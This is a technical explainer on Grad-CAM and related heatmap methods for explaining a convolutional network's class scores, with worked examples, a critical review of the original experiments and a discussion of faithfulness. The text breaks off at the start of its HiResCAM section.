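# Grad-CAM and deep Taylor decomposition: two ways to explain a convolutional network's score for a class

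## Class scores, feature maps and heatmaps

A convolutional neural network reads an image as a grid of numbers and returns a number, called a score, for each class in its training data, such as "tiger cat" or "boxer". There are often a thousand classes. Grad-CAM and deep Taylor decomposition each explain the score for one class by producing a heatmap, an array of numbers laid over the image or over a coarser grid, in which high values mark the places that mattered to that class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed the first method in *Grad-CAM*, and Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) proposed the second in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. People use these heatmaps to check whether a network's correct answer is based on the right part of the image.

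### From pixels to a class score

A network is a stack of layers made of neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the result on. Training sets the weights and biases. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, and the same small grid of weights, called a filter, is applied to every patch. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives 3 on a patch whose left column is black (0) and whose right column is white (1), and 0 on a uniform patch. Sliding the filter across the whole image produces a grid of numbers called its feature map, which has high values wherever dark turns to light from left to right. Filters in later layers work on feature maps instead of pixels, so they can respond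 to larger and more complicated patterns, perhaps an ear or a wheel.

Two simple operations come between the convolutions. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Pooling shrinks a feature map by replacing each small block of cells with its largest or average value. VGG-16, the network in many of the experiments by Selvaraju and colleagues, has feature maps of only 14 × 14 cells at its last convolutional layer, but each cell still corresponds to a region of the photograph. The fully connected layers above it lose this correspondence because each of their neurons takes input from every cell of every map.

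The top layer holds one neuron per class, and its output is the class score, or logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

With two classes, softmax turns scores of 4 and 2 into probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Scores of 104 and 102 give the same probabilities, since only the differences between scores matter. Grad-CAM explains a class's score before softmax, so its heatmap doesn't directly explain the class's probability, which also depends on the other classes' scores.

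Both methods use the gradient, the list of derivatives of the class score with respect to each number in some layer. Backpropagation computes it with the chain rule, multiplying local derivatives from the score back towards the pixels. A ReLU passes the derivative back unchanged if its neuron was active and replaces it with zero otherwise. Suppose a hidden neuron computes $h = \max(0, a - b)$ and the score is $2h$. At $a = 2$, $b = 1$, the neuron is active, and the derivatives of the score with respect to $a$ and $b$ are 2 and −2. At $a = 1$, $b = 2$, it is inactive and both derivatives are zero. One backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel and every cell of every feature map, so methods of this kind need little compute. Training also uses backpropagation to adjust the weights, but computing an explanation leaves them unchanged.

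### Sensitivity and contribution

For example, a class score that depends on two pixels, $y = 3a - 2b$, is 4 in an image where $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. The gradient measures the score's sensitivity to a small change in each pixel, which is 3 for $a$ and −2 for $b$. A pixel's contribution is how much of the score it accounts for. Here, $a$ contributes 3 × 2 = 6 and $b$ contributes −2 × 1 = −2, which add up to the score of 4.

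Here $a$ ranks first by both measures, but the two can disagree. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments that grow into a total capital of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. By sensitivity, the second investment is nearly ten times as important as the first. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes more, accounting for 105,000 dollars of the final sum compared with 10,000 for the second. Both rankings are correct, since the investor would use the gradient to decide where to put the next dollar and the contributions to see where the money came from.

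Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) write in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that, for a picture of a car, sensitivity analysis answers "what makes this image more/less a car?" but not the more basic question of what makes it a car. Their version of sensitivity analysis squares each derivative. In the two-pixel example, that gives 9 and 4, which add up to 13, the squared length of the gradient. This sum measures how steep the function is at that point and has no particular relation to the score of 4.

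Multiplying each input by its derivative gives the simplest heatmap of contributions, known as gradient × input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient × input gives a pixel a high value if the pixel is present in the image and the network reacts to it. For a linear score without a constant term, such as $3a - 2b$, the values add up to the score exactly. They also do so for deep ReLU networks without biases. Multiplying the input of such a network by any positive number multiplies the score by the same number, so the function is linear along the line from zero to the image, and the slope times the distance gives the whole score. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the values add up to the score only when the function is linear. The argument by Montavon and colleagues for bias-free networks shows that this condition is too strict.

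Real networks have biases, however, so the contributions may not add up to the score. If the score changes to $3a - 2b + 1$, it becomes 5, but the contributions still add up to 4 because the extra 1 belongs to no pixel. Gradient × input fails worse where the function flattens out. For example, the score $1 - \max(0, 1 - a)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $a$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At $a = 2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient × input assigns $a$ no contribution, even though the score would be 0 if $a$ were 0.

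The formula also implicitly measures each pixel's contribution to the score against a reference value of zero. If zero encodes black, every black pixel gets a contribution of exactly zero however strongly the network reacts to it, even in a picture of a black cat. Deep Taylor decomposition addresses this problem by choosing the reference point separately for each neuron.

A negative contribution, like the −2 above, is evidence against the class. Heatmaps that keep the sign usually show negative contributions in blue and positive ones in red. Taking absolute values or squares removes this distinction.

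### One heatmap per class

A network computes a score for each class, and an explanation of one score should be specific to that class. Selvaraju and colleagues open with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided backpropagation, an older method, carries a signal back from the class score to the pixels and blocks negative values at each ReLU. On this photograph, it produces nearly the same picture for "tiger cat" as for "boxer". Grad-CAM's heatmap covers the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", and a heatmap that changes with the class in this way is called class-discriminative.

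Testing whether a heatmap changes with the class being explained requires a network with several outputs. The first demonstration in the deep Taylor paper uses a network with only one. Each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the network has to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. The heatmaps put most of their weight on the digit to be detected, but there is no second class to explain, so the demonstration can't show whether the map would change.

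Heatmaps for two classes should differ clearly when the evidence for each class lies in a different part of the image, as with a cat on one side and a dog on the other. For two similar classes, the evidence may lie in the same place. Suppose the score for "husky" is $y = 3a - 2b$ and the score for "malamute" is $z = 3a - 4b$, where $a$ and $b$ are pixel values. At $a = 2$, $b = 1$, husky scores 4 and malamute scores 2. The contributions of $a$ and $b$ are 6 and −2 for husky, and 6 and −4 for malamute. The two heatmaps look much alike, as they should, because pixel $a$ contributes equally to both scores.

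In the same example, the heatmap for the winning class does not explain why it won. Pixel $a$ dominates the husky map, but it adds 6 points to both breeds' scores, so it does not affect which one wins. The husky's lead is $y - z = 2b$, which comes entirely from pixel $b$, and the husky map shows that pixel as evidence *against* husky.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish the question "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and count Grad-CAM among the methods that address only the first. An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues unintentionally illustrates this limit. They altered the cat-and-dog photograph imperceptibly until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness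 to adversarial noise, and it is, but someone who saw only those two maps could not tell that the network had classified the picture as an airliner.

The comparative question does have an answer within the same machinery. One can explain the difference between two scores instead of a single score, which is the target that *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) adopts for its own method, and *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to "Why P, rather than Q?" by feeding it a different gradient. A third option is to start the backward pass from the softmax probability. The derivative of $p_t$ is proportional to

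$$\nabla y_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla y_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{y_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{y_k}}$$

so the gradients of the rival classes come off automatically, and the strongest rivals count most.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, re-ran a 2022 study on a VGG-16 network fine-tuned on photographs of birds, using images where the second-best class had a probability above 0.1. Maps from the plain scores looked much the same for the top two classes and differed mostly in intensity, whereas maps from the softmax output were almost complementary. They then kept only the regions that a Grad-CAM map (without its final ReLU) marked as positive for the runner-up class, and blurred the rest. The runner-up's share of the probability between the top two rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the plain-score map and to 0.759 with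 the softmax map. This suggests that when two classes are closely matched, the plain-score map leaves out much of what made the network favour one over the other.

### Faithful, plausible, or merely class-discriminative

A heatmap is faithful if it reflects what the network computed, and plausible if it convinces a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the network's workings would not need the explanation. Ancona and colleagues add that people favour maps that match their expectations over maps that may be closer to the network's behaviour. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a faithful map identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Probably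 no heatmap of a deep network fully meets this definition, and Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

A heatmap can look wrong and still be faithful to the network. In one of the bird photographs, Eriksson and colleagues found that the softmax-based map for the top class put heavy weight on a few spots of the background. If the network did use those spots, the map is correct and the fault lies in the network, though a person grading heatmaps by eye would mark the map down. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This is consistent with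 the network having relied on gender, as the heatmaps suggested, but balancing the data would likely have helped whatever the heatmaps had shown.

A map can also be plausible without being faithful. Guided backpropagation draws crisp outlines of the objects in an image, but Sarpong and Commey report that Adebayo and colleagues found it draws similar outlines after the network's trained weights are replaced with random numbers. The outlines are therefore very unlikely to show what the network learned. They also aren't class-discriminative, as the cat and dog example showed.

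Being class-discriminative does not make a map faithful either. A program could ignore the network altogether and, given the word "cat", colour in the cat from a hand-drawn outline. Its maps would change with the class and look convincing, but they would contain no information about the network. The example is artificial, but it shows why we should be careful with any test that scores heatmaps by their overlap with the object.

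In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on brain tumour scans with an extra objective that rewards consistent Grad-CAM maps. The share of scans in which the map's brightest point fell inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. They also ran three tests of faithfulness, which alter the image and measure the change in the class probability. Results improved on one, got worse on another and stayed level on the third. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, so the size of the effect means little. Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour. A network could use those parts, and a faithful map of that network should then highlight areas outside the tumour.

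A faithful method can produce nearly identical maps for two classes, as in the husky and malamute example. Such maps are a warning sign only when the evidence for the two classes lies in different parts of the image.

Grad-CAM and deep Taylor decomposition both produce a heatmap by working backward from the class score. Grad-CAM stops at a late convolutional layer, weights each feature map there by the average gradient of the score with respect to that map, and adds the weighted maps into one coarse heatmap. Deep Taylor decomposition continues to the input, using fixed rules to redistribute the score from layer to layer until each pixel has a share of it.

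## Grad-CAM: feature maps weighted by their average gradient

Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping (CAM), a simpler method that works only for networks whose final layers have a particular form. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) showed in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* that changing the order of two sums gives a heatmap for any class in such a network.

### Class activation mapping

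In these networks, the last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with one number, the average of its cells. A single linear layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Let $A_{ij}^k$ be the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of cells in a map, and $w_k^c$ the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. The class score is

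$$y_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\right)$$

The middle expression averages each map over the image and then adds up the maps. The one on the right adds up the maps at each cell and then averages over the image. The total is the same, but the sum in the right-hand brackets has a value at every cell, and these values are the CAM heatmap. Their average is exactly the class score. (Zhou and colleagues set the linear layer's bias to zero, since it had little or no effect on accuracy.)

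Take a toy network with two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, and a photograph with a cat at the top left and a dog along the bottom. Suppose the feature maps are

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both average 1. If the weights for "cat" are 3 and −1, the cat score is 3 − 1 = 2. If the weights for "dog" are −1 and 4, the dog score is 3. The two heatmaps are

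$$M^{\text{cat}} = 3A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{\text{dog}} = -A^1 + 4A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 0 \\ 8 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and their cells average 2 and 3, as they should. Both heatmaps use the same feature maps, so the difference between them comes entirely from the weights. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a domed building, the heatmap for "dome" covers the round upper part and the heatmap for "palace" covers the flat part below.

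CAM's drawback is that it needs a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer. AlexNet and VGG, two widely used networks of the time, have several fully connected layers there instead. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, along with some of the layers before them so that the last feature maps would have at least 13 × 13 cells. They then added a new convolutional layer, the pooling and a linear layer, and trained the result further on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

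Rebuilding the networks this way made them somewhat less accurate. The share of images for which the network's first guess was wrong (the top-1 error) rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. For AlexNet it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. A more basic problem is that the heatmap explains the rebuilt network, so someone who wants to know why a particular VGG-16 got a picture wrong can't find out from it.

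### The Grad-CAM algorithm

Selvaraju and colleagues leave the network as it is and compute the weights from the gradient. To explain the score for class $c$:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the class score $y_c$ and the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, after its ReLU.
2. Backpropagate from $y_c$ alone, with the gradient at the top set to 1 for class $c$ and 0 for all other classes, and stop at that convolutional layer. This gives the derivative of $y_c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map.
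3. Average the derivatives over the cells of each map to get its channel weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

4. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight, add up the results and replace negative values with zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

5. Enlarge $L^c$ to the size of the image with bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new cells by blending the nearest old ones, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1 for display.

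Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that it typically needs a tenth as much computation as methods that repeatedly alter the image and measure how the score changes.

The channel weight $\alpha_k^c$ measures how the class score responds when the whole of map $k$ gets slightly stronger. If every cell of the map went up by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, the score would change by $Z\alpha_k^c\varepsilon$. Step 4 multiplies this weight by the map's activation at each cell. This is gradient × input again, applied to the feature maps instead of the pixels, except that the gradient is averaged over each map, which discards any differences in the gradient between locations.

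Grad-CAM's weights for a class depend on the image, unlike CAM's, because the gradient depends on which neurons above the layer are active. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the averages of the two maps in the toy network, and suppose the cat score were $3F_1 - \max(0, F_2 - 2)$. In the cat-and-dog photograph, $F_2 = 1$, so the neuron that computes $\max(0, F_2 - 2)$ is inactive and the second map gets a channel weight of zero. In a photograph with a bigger dog, where $F_2 = 3$, the neuron is active and the weight is −1/4.

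Rescaling in the last step makes heatmaps easy to look at but hides how strong they were. Even a class with a very low score gets a map whose brightest point is 1, as the winning class does, unless the map is zero everywhere. This probably helps explain why the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" looked normal in the airliner experiment.

### Where Grad-CAM and CAM coincide

If a network already has the top that CAM requires, Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap. Starting from the class score of such a network,

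$$y_c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^k \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

The derivative is the same at every cell, so averaging it over the $Z$ cells changes nothing, and the channel weight is

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{w_k^c}{Z} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

Each channel weight is CAM's weight divided by the same constant, so $L^c = \text{ReLU}(M^c)/Z$, and rescaling removes the constant. In the toy network, the channel weights for "cat" are 0.75 and −0.25, which gives

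$$L^{\text{cat}} = \text{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the CAM heatmap for "cat" divided by 4, with its negative cells set to zero. The cells no longer average to the class score, so even in this case a Grad-CAM heatmap isn't a breakdown of the score.

In a short companion paper, Selvaraju and colleagues write that the two sets of weights are exactly equal where CAM applies. This is true if the pooling layer sums the cells, as in Zhou and colleagues' formulas. If it averages them, the weights differ by a factor of $1/Z$, as in the longer versions of the paper.

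The proof is most useful for networks such as ResNets, which normally end in global average pooling and one linear layer. At their last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM is CAM with negative values removed, and averaging the gradient loses no information because each feature map's gradient is the same in every cell. VGG-16 has fully connected layers on top, so its gradient can differ from cell to cell, and the proof doesn't establish whether the average summarizes it well.

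### The choice of layer, the ReLU and the negated map

Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to large patterns, such as parts of objects, while its cells still correspond to places in the image. When they used earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 for "tiger cat", the heatmaps got steadily worse the earlier the layer. In a 200-layer ResNet, the heatmap changed little between neighbouring layers but changed more where a layer shrinks the feature maps.

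This makes sense because each feature map gets only one weight. A filter for vertical edges is active on the cat, the dog and the door frame behind them, but a single weight makes its map count either for or against "cat" in all of those places. A filter for cat ears is active mostly on the cat, so one weight is enough. But "worse" here means that the heatmap covers the cat less well, which is a judgement of plausibility. The early layers matter just as much to the class score, since everything the last layer receives has gone through them.

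The ReLU in step 4 has a similar justification. Selvaraju and colleagues want to show only the features that raise the class score, and they expect cells with negative values to belong to other classes. They tested this choice by measuring how often a box drawn around the heatmap failed to locate the object in ImageNet photographs, along with several other variations:

| Version of Grad-CAM (one crop per image) | Top-1 localisation error |
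|---|---|
| Standard | 59.65% |
| Without the ReLU | 74.98% |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19% |
| Maximum of the gradients instead of the average | 59.96% |
| Guided backpropagation's rule at each ReLU | 59.14% |
| Deconvolution's rule at each ReLU | 83.95% |

The ReLU clearly helps locate objects, while the choice between average and maximum makes little difference on this test. Two variations beat the standard version, but Selvaraju and colleagues kept the true, signed gradient because the maps for "tiger cat" looked worse with absolute values and were less class-discriminative with guided backpropagation's rule. They point out that most ImageNet photographs contain objects of only one class. A method that highlights every object, regardless of class, does well on such photographs, so a low localisation error is weak evidence that a heatmap is class-discriminative.

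To show evidence against a class, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradient and leave everything else as it is. For "cat" in the toy network, the channel weights become −0.75 and 0.25, and the heatmap is

$$\text{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} -3 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cells along the bottom, where the dog is, lower the cat score. Setting the second feature map to zero would raise that score from 2 to 3. The negated heatmap contains the values that the ReLU removed from the ordinary heatmap, with their signs flipped, so a single map in red and blue would show both heatmaps.

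Selvaraju and colleagues call the negated maps counterfactual explanations, because removing what the maps highlight should make the network more confident in the class. The method predicts this effect from the gradient, without removing anything and running the network again. The prediction is exact for the toy network only because its top is linear.

### Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM

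A heatmap of 14 × 14 cells can show that the cat mattered for the "tiger cat" score, but it is too coarse to show whether the stripes or the ears did. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combine Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, which gives a value for every pixel.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, developed guided backpropagation to see which parts of an image activate a given neuron. It differs from ordinary backpropagation only at ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal there if the neuron was inactive when the image went through the network. Deconvolution, an older method by Zeiler and Fergus, blocks the signal if it is negative, whether or not the neuron was active. Guided backpropagation blocks it in either case. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes ordinary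 backpropagation as blocking based on the activations from below, deconvolution based on the signal from above, and guided backpropagation based on both.

The table shows what each method passes on for four neurons:

| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Backpropagation | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
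| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron in the third row is active and lowers the score. The true gradient includes its −6, but guided backpropagation drops it because Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see only what raises the activation. The result is much cleaner to look at, though, as they note, it is no longer a true gradient. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out only if it has a path to the output along which every ReLU is active and every derivative is positive. Few pixels have such a path, so most of the picture is blank and the outlines of objects stand out.

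Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM heatmap to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation picture. The product is zero wherever the heatmap is zero, so for "tiger cat" the dog disappears and the cat remains in fine detail. Using deconvolution in place of guided backpropagation gave similar pictures with more artefacts.

Selvaraju and colleagues note that the Guided Grad-CAM image highlights the cat's stripes, which they consider important for predicting "tiger cat". But the image can't show that the stripes matter for this class, because guided backpropagation draws them for "boxer" as well. Grad-CAM selects the region, and all the detail inside it comes from guided backpropagation, which hardly responds to the class. The fine lines therefore add little to what Grad-CAM's coarse map already shows about where the evidence for "tiger cat" lies.

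### The original experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues posted the Grad-CAM paper in 2016, presented it at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2017 and published an extended version in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2019. The conference version already contains the main experiments.

The first is the localisation task of the 2015 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC-15), in which a method has to name the object and draw a box around it. VGG-16 had learned only from class labels, so the boxes came from the heatmaps. Grad-CAM had a top-1 error of 56.51%, compared with 57.20% for CAM. When the network was allowed five guesses, Grad-CAM's error was slightly higher than CAM's, at 46.41% compared with 45.14%.

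The comparison is a little unfair to CAM as a way of finding objects. An answer with the wrong class counts as wrong even if the box is right, and CAM had to use the rebuilt VGG, which misclassifies more images. If the unmodified network's classification error was the 31.2% that Zhou and colleagues measured, Grad-CAM located the object in about 63% of the images its network classified correctly. For CAM, the figure is about 64%. The heatmaps seem about equally good, and Grad-CAM's small lead on the first guess comes from not having to rebuild the classifier in a way that makes it less accurate. Avoiding that loss of accuracy is still a real advantage, and it is the one Selvaraju and colleagues set out to gain.

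The next experiment was a pointing game, in which a heatmap scores a hit if its highest value falls on an object of the right class. The original game doesn't penalise a method for highlighting something when the class is absent, so Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules. Each method had to produce heatmaps for the network's five most likely classes and could reject a class if the heatmap's highest value was below a threshold. Correctly rejecting an absent class also counted as a hit. With a GoogLeNet network trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with many objects, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and a rival method, c-MWP (contrastive marginal winning probability), scored 60.30%. c-MWP tended to highlight arbitrary regions for absent classes. The new rules suit a method whose values are low for absent classes, and Grad-CAM's developers wrote them, so the ten-point lead is less persuasive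 than it would have been under someone else's rules.

Two experiments tested the explanations on people. In the first, 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at explanations of photographs that contained objects of exactly two classes and had to say which class each explanation was for. The experiment used 90 pairs of image and class, each shown with four methods, and nine people rated each explanation. Workers chose the right class 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with deconvolution alone, and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone.

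Guessing between two classes gives 50%, so guided backpropagation didn't help workers identify the class, which is consistent with the cat-and-dog example. Guided Grad-CAM did help, but they still got nearly four in ten wrong. The workers never saw the plain Grad-CAM heatmap, so their accuracy with it is unknown.

In the second study, 54 workers compared explanations from AlexNet and VGG-16. VGG-16 is more accurate on this dataset, with a mean average precision of 79.09 compared with 69.20 for AlexNet. Both networks had given the same correct answer for every image, so the workers could judge them only by their explanations. They rated the networks relative to each other on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favour VGG-16. The average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

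Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people trust the better network. However, guided backpropagation alone produced most of the effect, and its pictures depend little on the class or the trained weights. People may have preferred the better network only because its pictures were tidier.

The most direct test of faithfulness used occlusion. This method covers one patch of the image at a time, runs the network again and records how much the class score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues compared each heatmap with the occlusion map for the same image, averaging over 2,510 photographs. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put all locations in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated:

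| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Selvaraju and colleagues take this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. Its correlation of 0.254 is higher than theirs but still low. Squared, it is about 0.06, so the order of importance in the Grad-CAM map accounts for only around 6% of the variation in the order from occlusion. Some of the disagreement may come from occlusion, whose maps depend on patch size. They tried patches from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and chose 35 × 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. The gap between Grad-CAM and CAM may also partly reflect the networks they explained, which differed because CAM requires a rebuilt and retrained network.

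The doctor-and-nurse network best illustrates what Grad-CAM is for. Selvaraju and colleagues first trained it on the top 250 search results for each profession, and they kept the number of images per class the same when they balanced the training set. In their examples, the retrained network's heatmaps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves instead of faces and hairstyles. These heatmaps are better evidence than the rise in accuracy that the network had changed what it relied on, although the researchers showed only a few pictures, which they picked themselves.

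Grad-CAM also works for any other output that has a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that writes captions by starting the backward pass from the log probability of the caption. The heatmap for a caption about a man with a pizza covered the man and the pizza but not a woman nearby, whom the caption didn't mention. They also applied it to a network that answers questions about images, asking for the colour of a fire hydrant. The heatmap covered the red lower part for the answer "red" and the yellow cap for "yellow". They compared heatmaps like these with records of where people looked when answering 1,374 questions, and found a rank correlation of 0.136. This is above chance, but it also depends on how closely the network resembles people, so it doesn't test the heatmap alone.

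### Grad-CAM in 2026

A decade later, Grad-CAM is still the usual starting point. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) review 57 papers on methods of this family in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* and conclude that Grad-CAM and its close relatives remain the fastest and most convenient tools for a first diagnosis. They left out studies that only apply Grad-CAM, so their review doesn't measure how many people use it, but they mention that such studies are common.

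Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse, its average gradient can miss evidence in a small part of the image, and the gradient can be close to zero when the network is already confident. Most of the newer methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps but change how the weights are computed. Score-CAM, for example, multiplies the image by each enlarged feature map, runs the network on the result and uses the class score as the weight, so it needs no gradients. This often gives cleaner heatmaps, but when researchers applied it to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, it needed thousands of forward passes for one explanation. A variant called gScoreCAM uses gradients to pick the most promising feature maps first, and is about eight times faster.

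Finer-CAM keeps the weighting method but explains the difference between the scores of two similar classes instead of a single class's score. This made Grad-CAM heatmaps better at locating the relevant parts of birds and cars. It is the same solution as for the husky and the malamute, and it also requires someone to choose a sensible class to compare with.

Researchers also use these heatmaps as training data. Drawing exact outlines of every object in thousands of photographs is expensive, so they train a classifier on class labels, then train a second network on its heatmaps, which serve as rough outlines. A heatmap that covers the whole object is best for this purpose, even if the classifier used only the head, though it would then mislead anyone trying to diagnose the classifier.

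Eshghi and colleagues find that papers in this area differ in the layer they explain, the threshold they apply to the heatmap and the way they alter images to test it, so their results often can't be compared. They recommend that authors always state these choices, the exact output being explained and any rescaling.

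## What averaging the gradient over locations discards

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over locations to give each feature map a single weight, so its heatmap doesn't reflect how the same feature can affect the score differently in different parts of an image. Blue at the top of a photograph might raise the score for "airliner", while blue at the bottom, where water would be, might lower it. VGG-16 can learn this difference because the fully connected layers above its last feature maps have separate weights for different positions.

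### A worked example

Suppose the last convolutional layer produces two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, and one linear layer without a bias computes the class score from their eight values. The feature maps and the gradients of the score with respect to them are

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad G^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad G^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

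The gradients of a linear layer are its weights, so the score is 2 × 3 + 2 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 6. Grad-CAM averages each gradient, which gives channel weights of (3 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and 1. Its heatmap is

$$0.5A^1 + A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying gradient and activation cell by cell, an operation written ⊙, gives a different picture:

$$G^1 \odot A^1 + G^2 \odot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

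These values add up to the score of 6, and they correctly predict how the score changes if we set both feature maps to zero in one cell. Removing the top left lowers the score from 6 to 0, removing the top right lowers it to 4, and removing the bottom right raises it to 8. Grad-CAM ranks the top right first and marks the bottom right as support for the class, although that cell lowered the score. Grad-CAM's final ReLU can't correct this, since that cell's Grad-CAM value is positive.

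The first feature map has a 2 in both the top left and the bottom right, and the second has a 0 in both. Any method that gives each map one weight must therefore assign these two cells the same value, whatever the weights are.

The Grad-CAM values add up to only 4. In general, before the ReLU, the two totals differ by

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k G_{ij}^k A_{ij}^k - \sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k = Z\sum_k \text{cov}(G^k, A^k)$$

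where the covariance runs over the $Z$ cells and is positive if the gradient tends to be higher where the map is more active. In the example, it is 0.5 for the first map and 0 for the second, and 4 × 0.5 makes up the missing 2.

### HiResCAM and its guarantee

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose leaving out the average. Their method, HiResCAM, uses the cell-by-cell product:

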